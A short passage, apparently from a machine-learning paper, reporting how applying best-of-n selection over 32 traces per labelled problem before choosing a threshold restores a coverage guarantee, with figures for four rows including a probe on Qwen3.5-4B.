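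An operator can restore the guarantee by applying the same best-of-n selection to the labelled problems before choosing the threshold. With 32 traces per problem, this reduced average coverage to 0.5% or less in three of the four rows. In the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, coverage rose from 9% to 22%, because selection had reduced that model's error rate to 12%, below its target of 16%.
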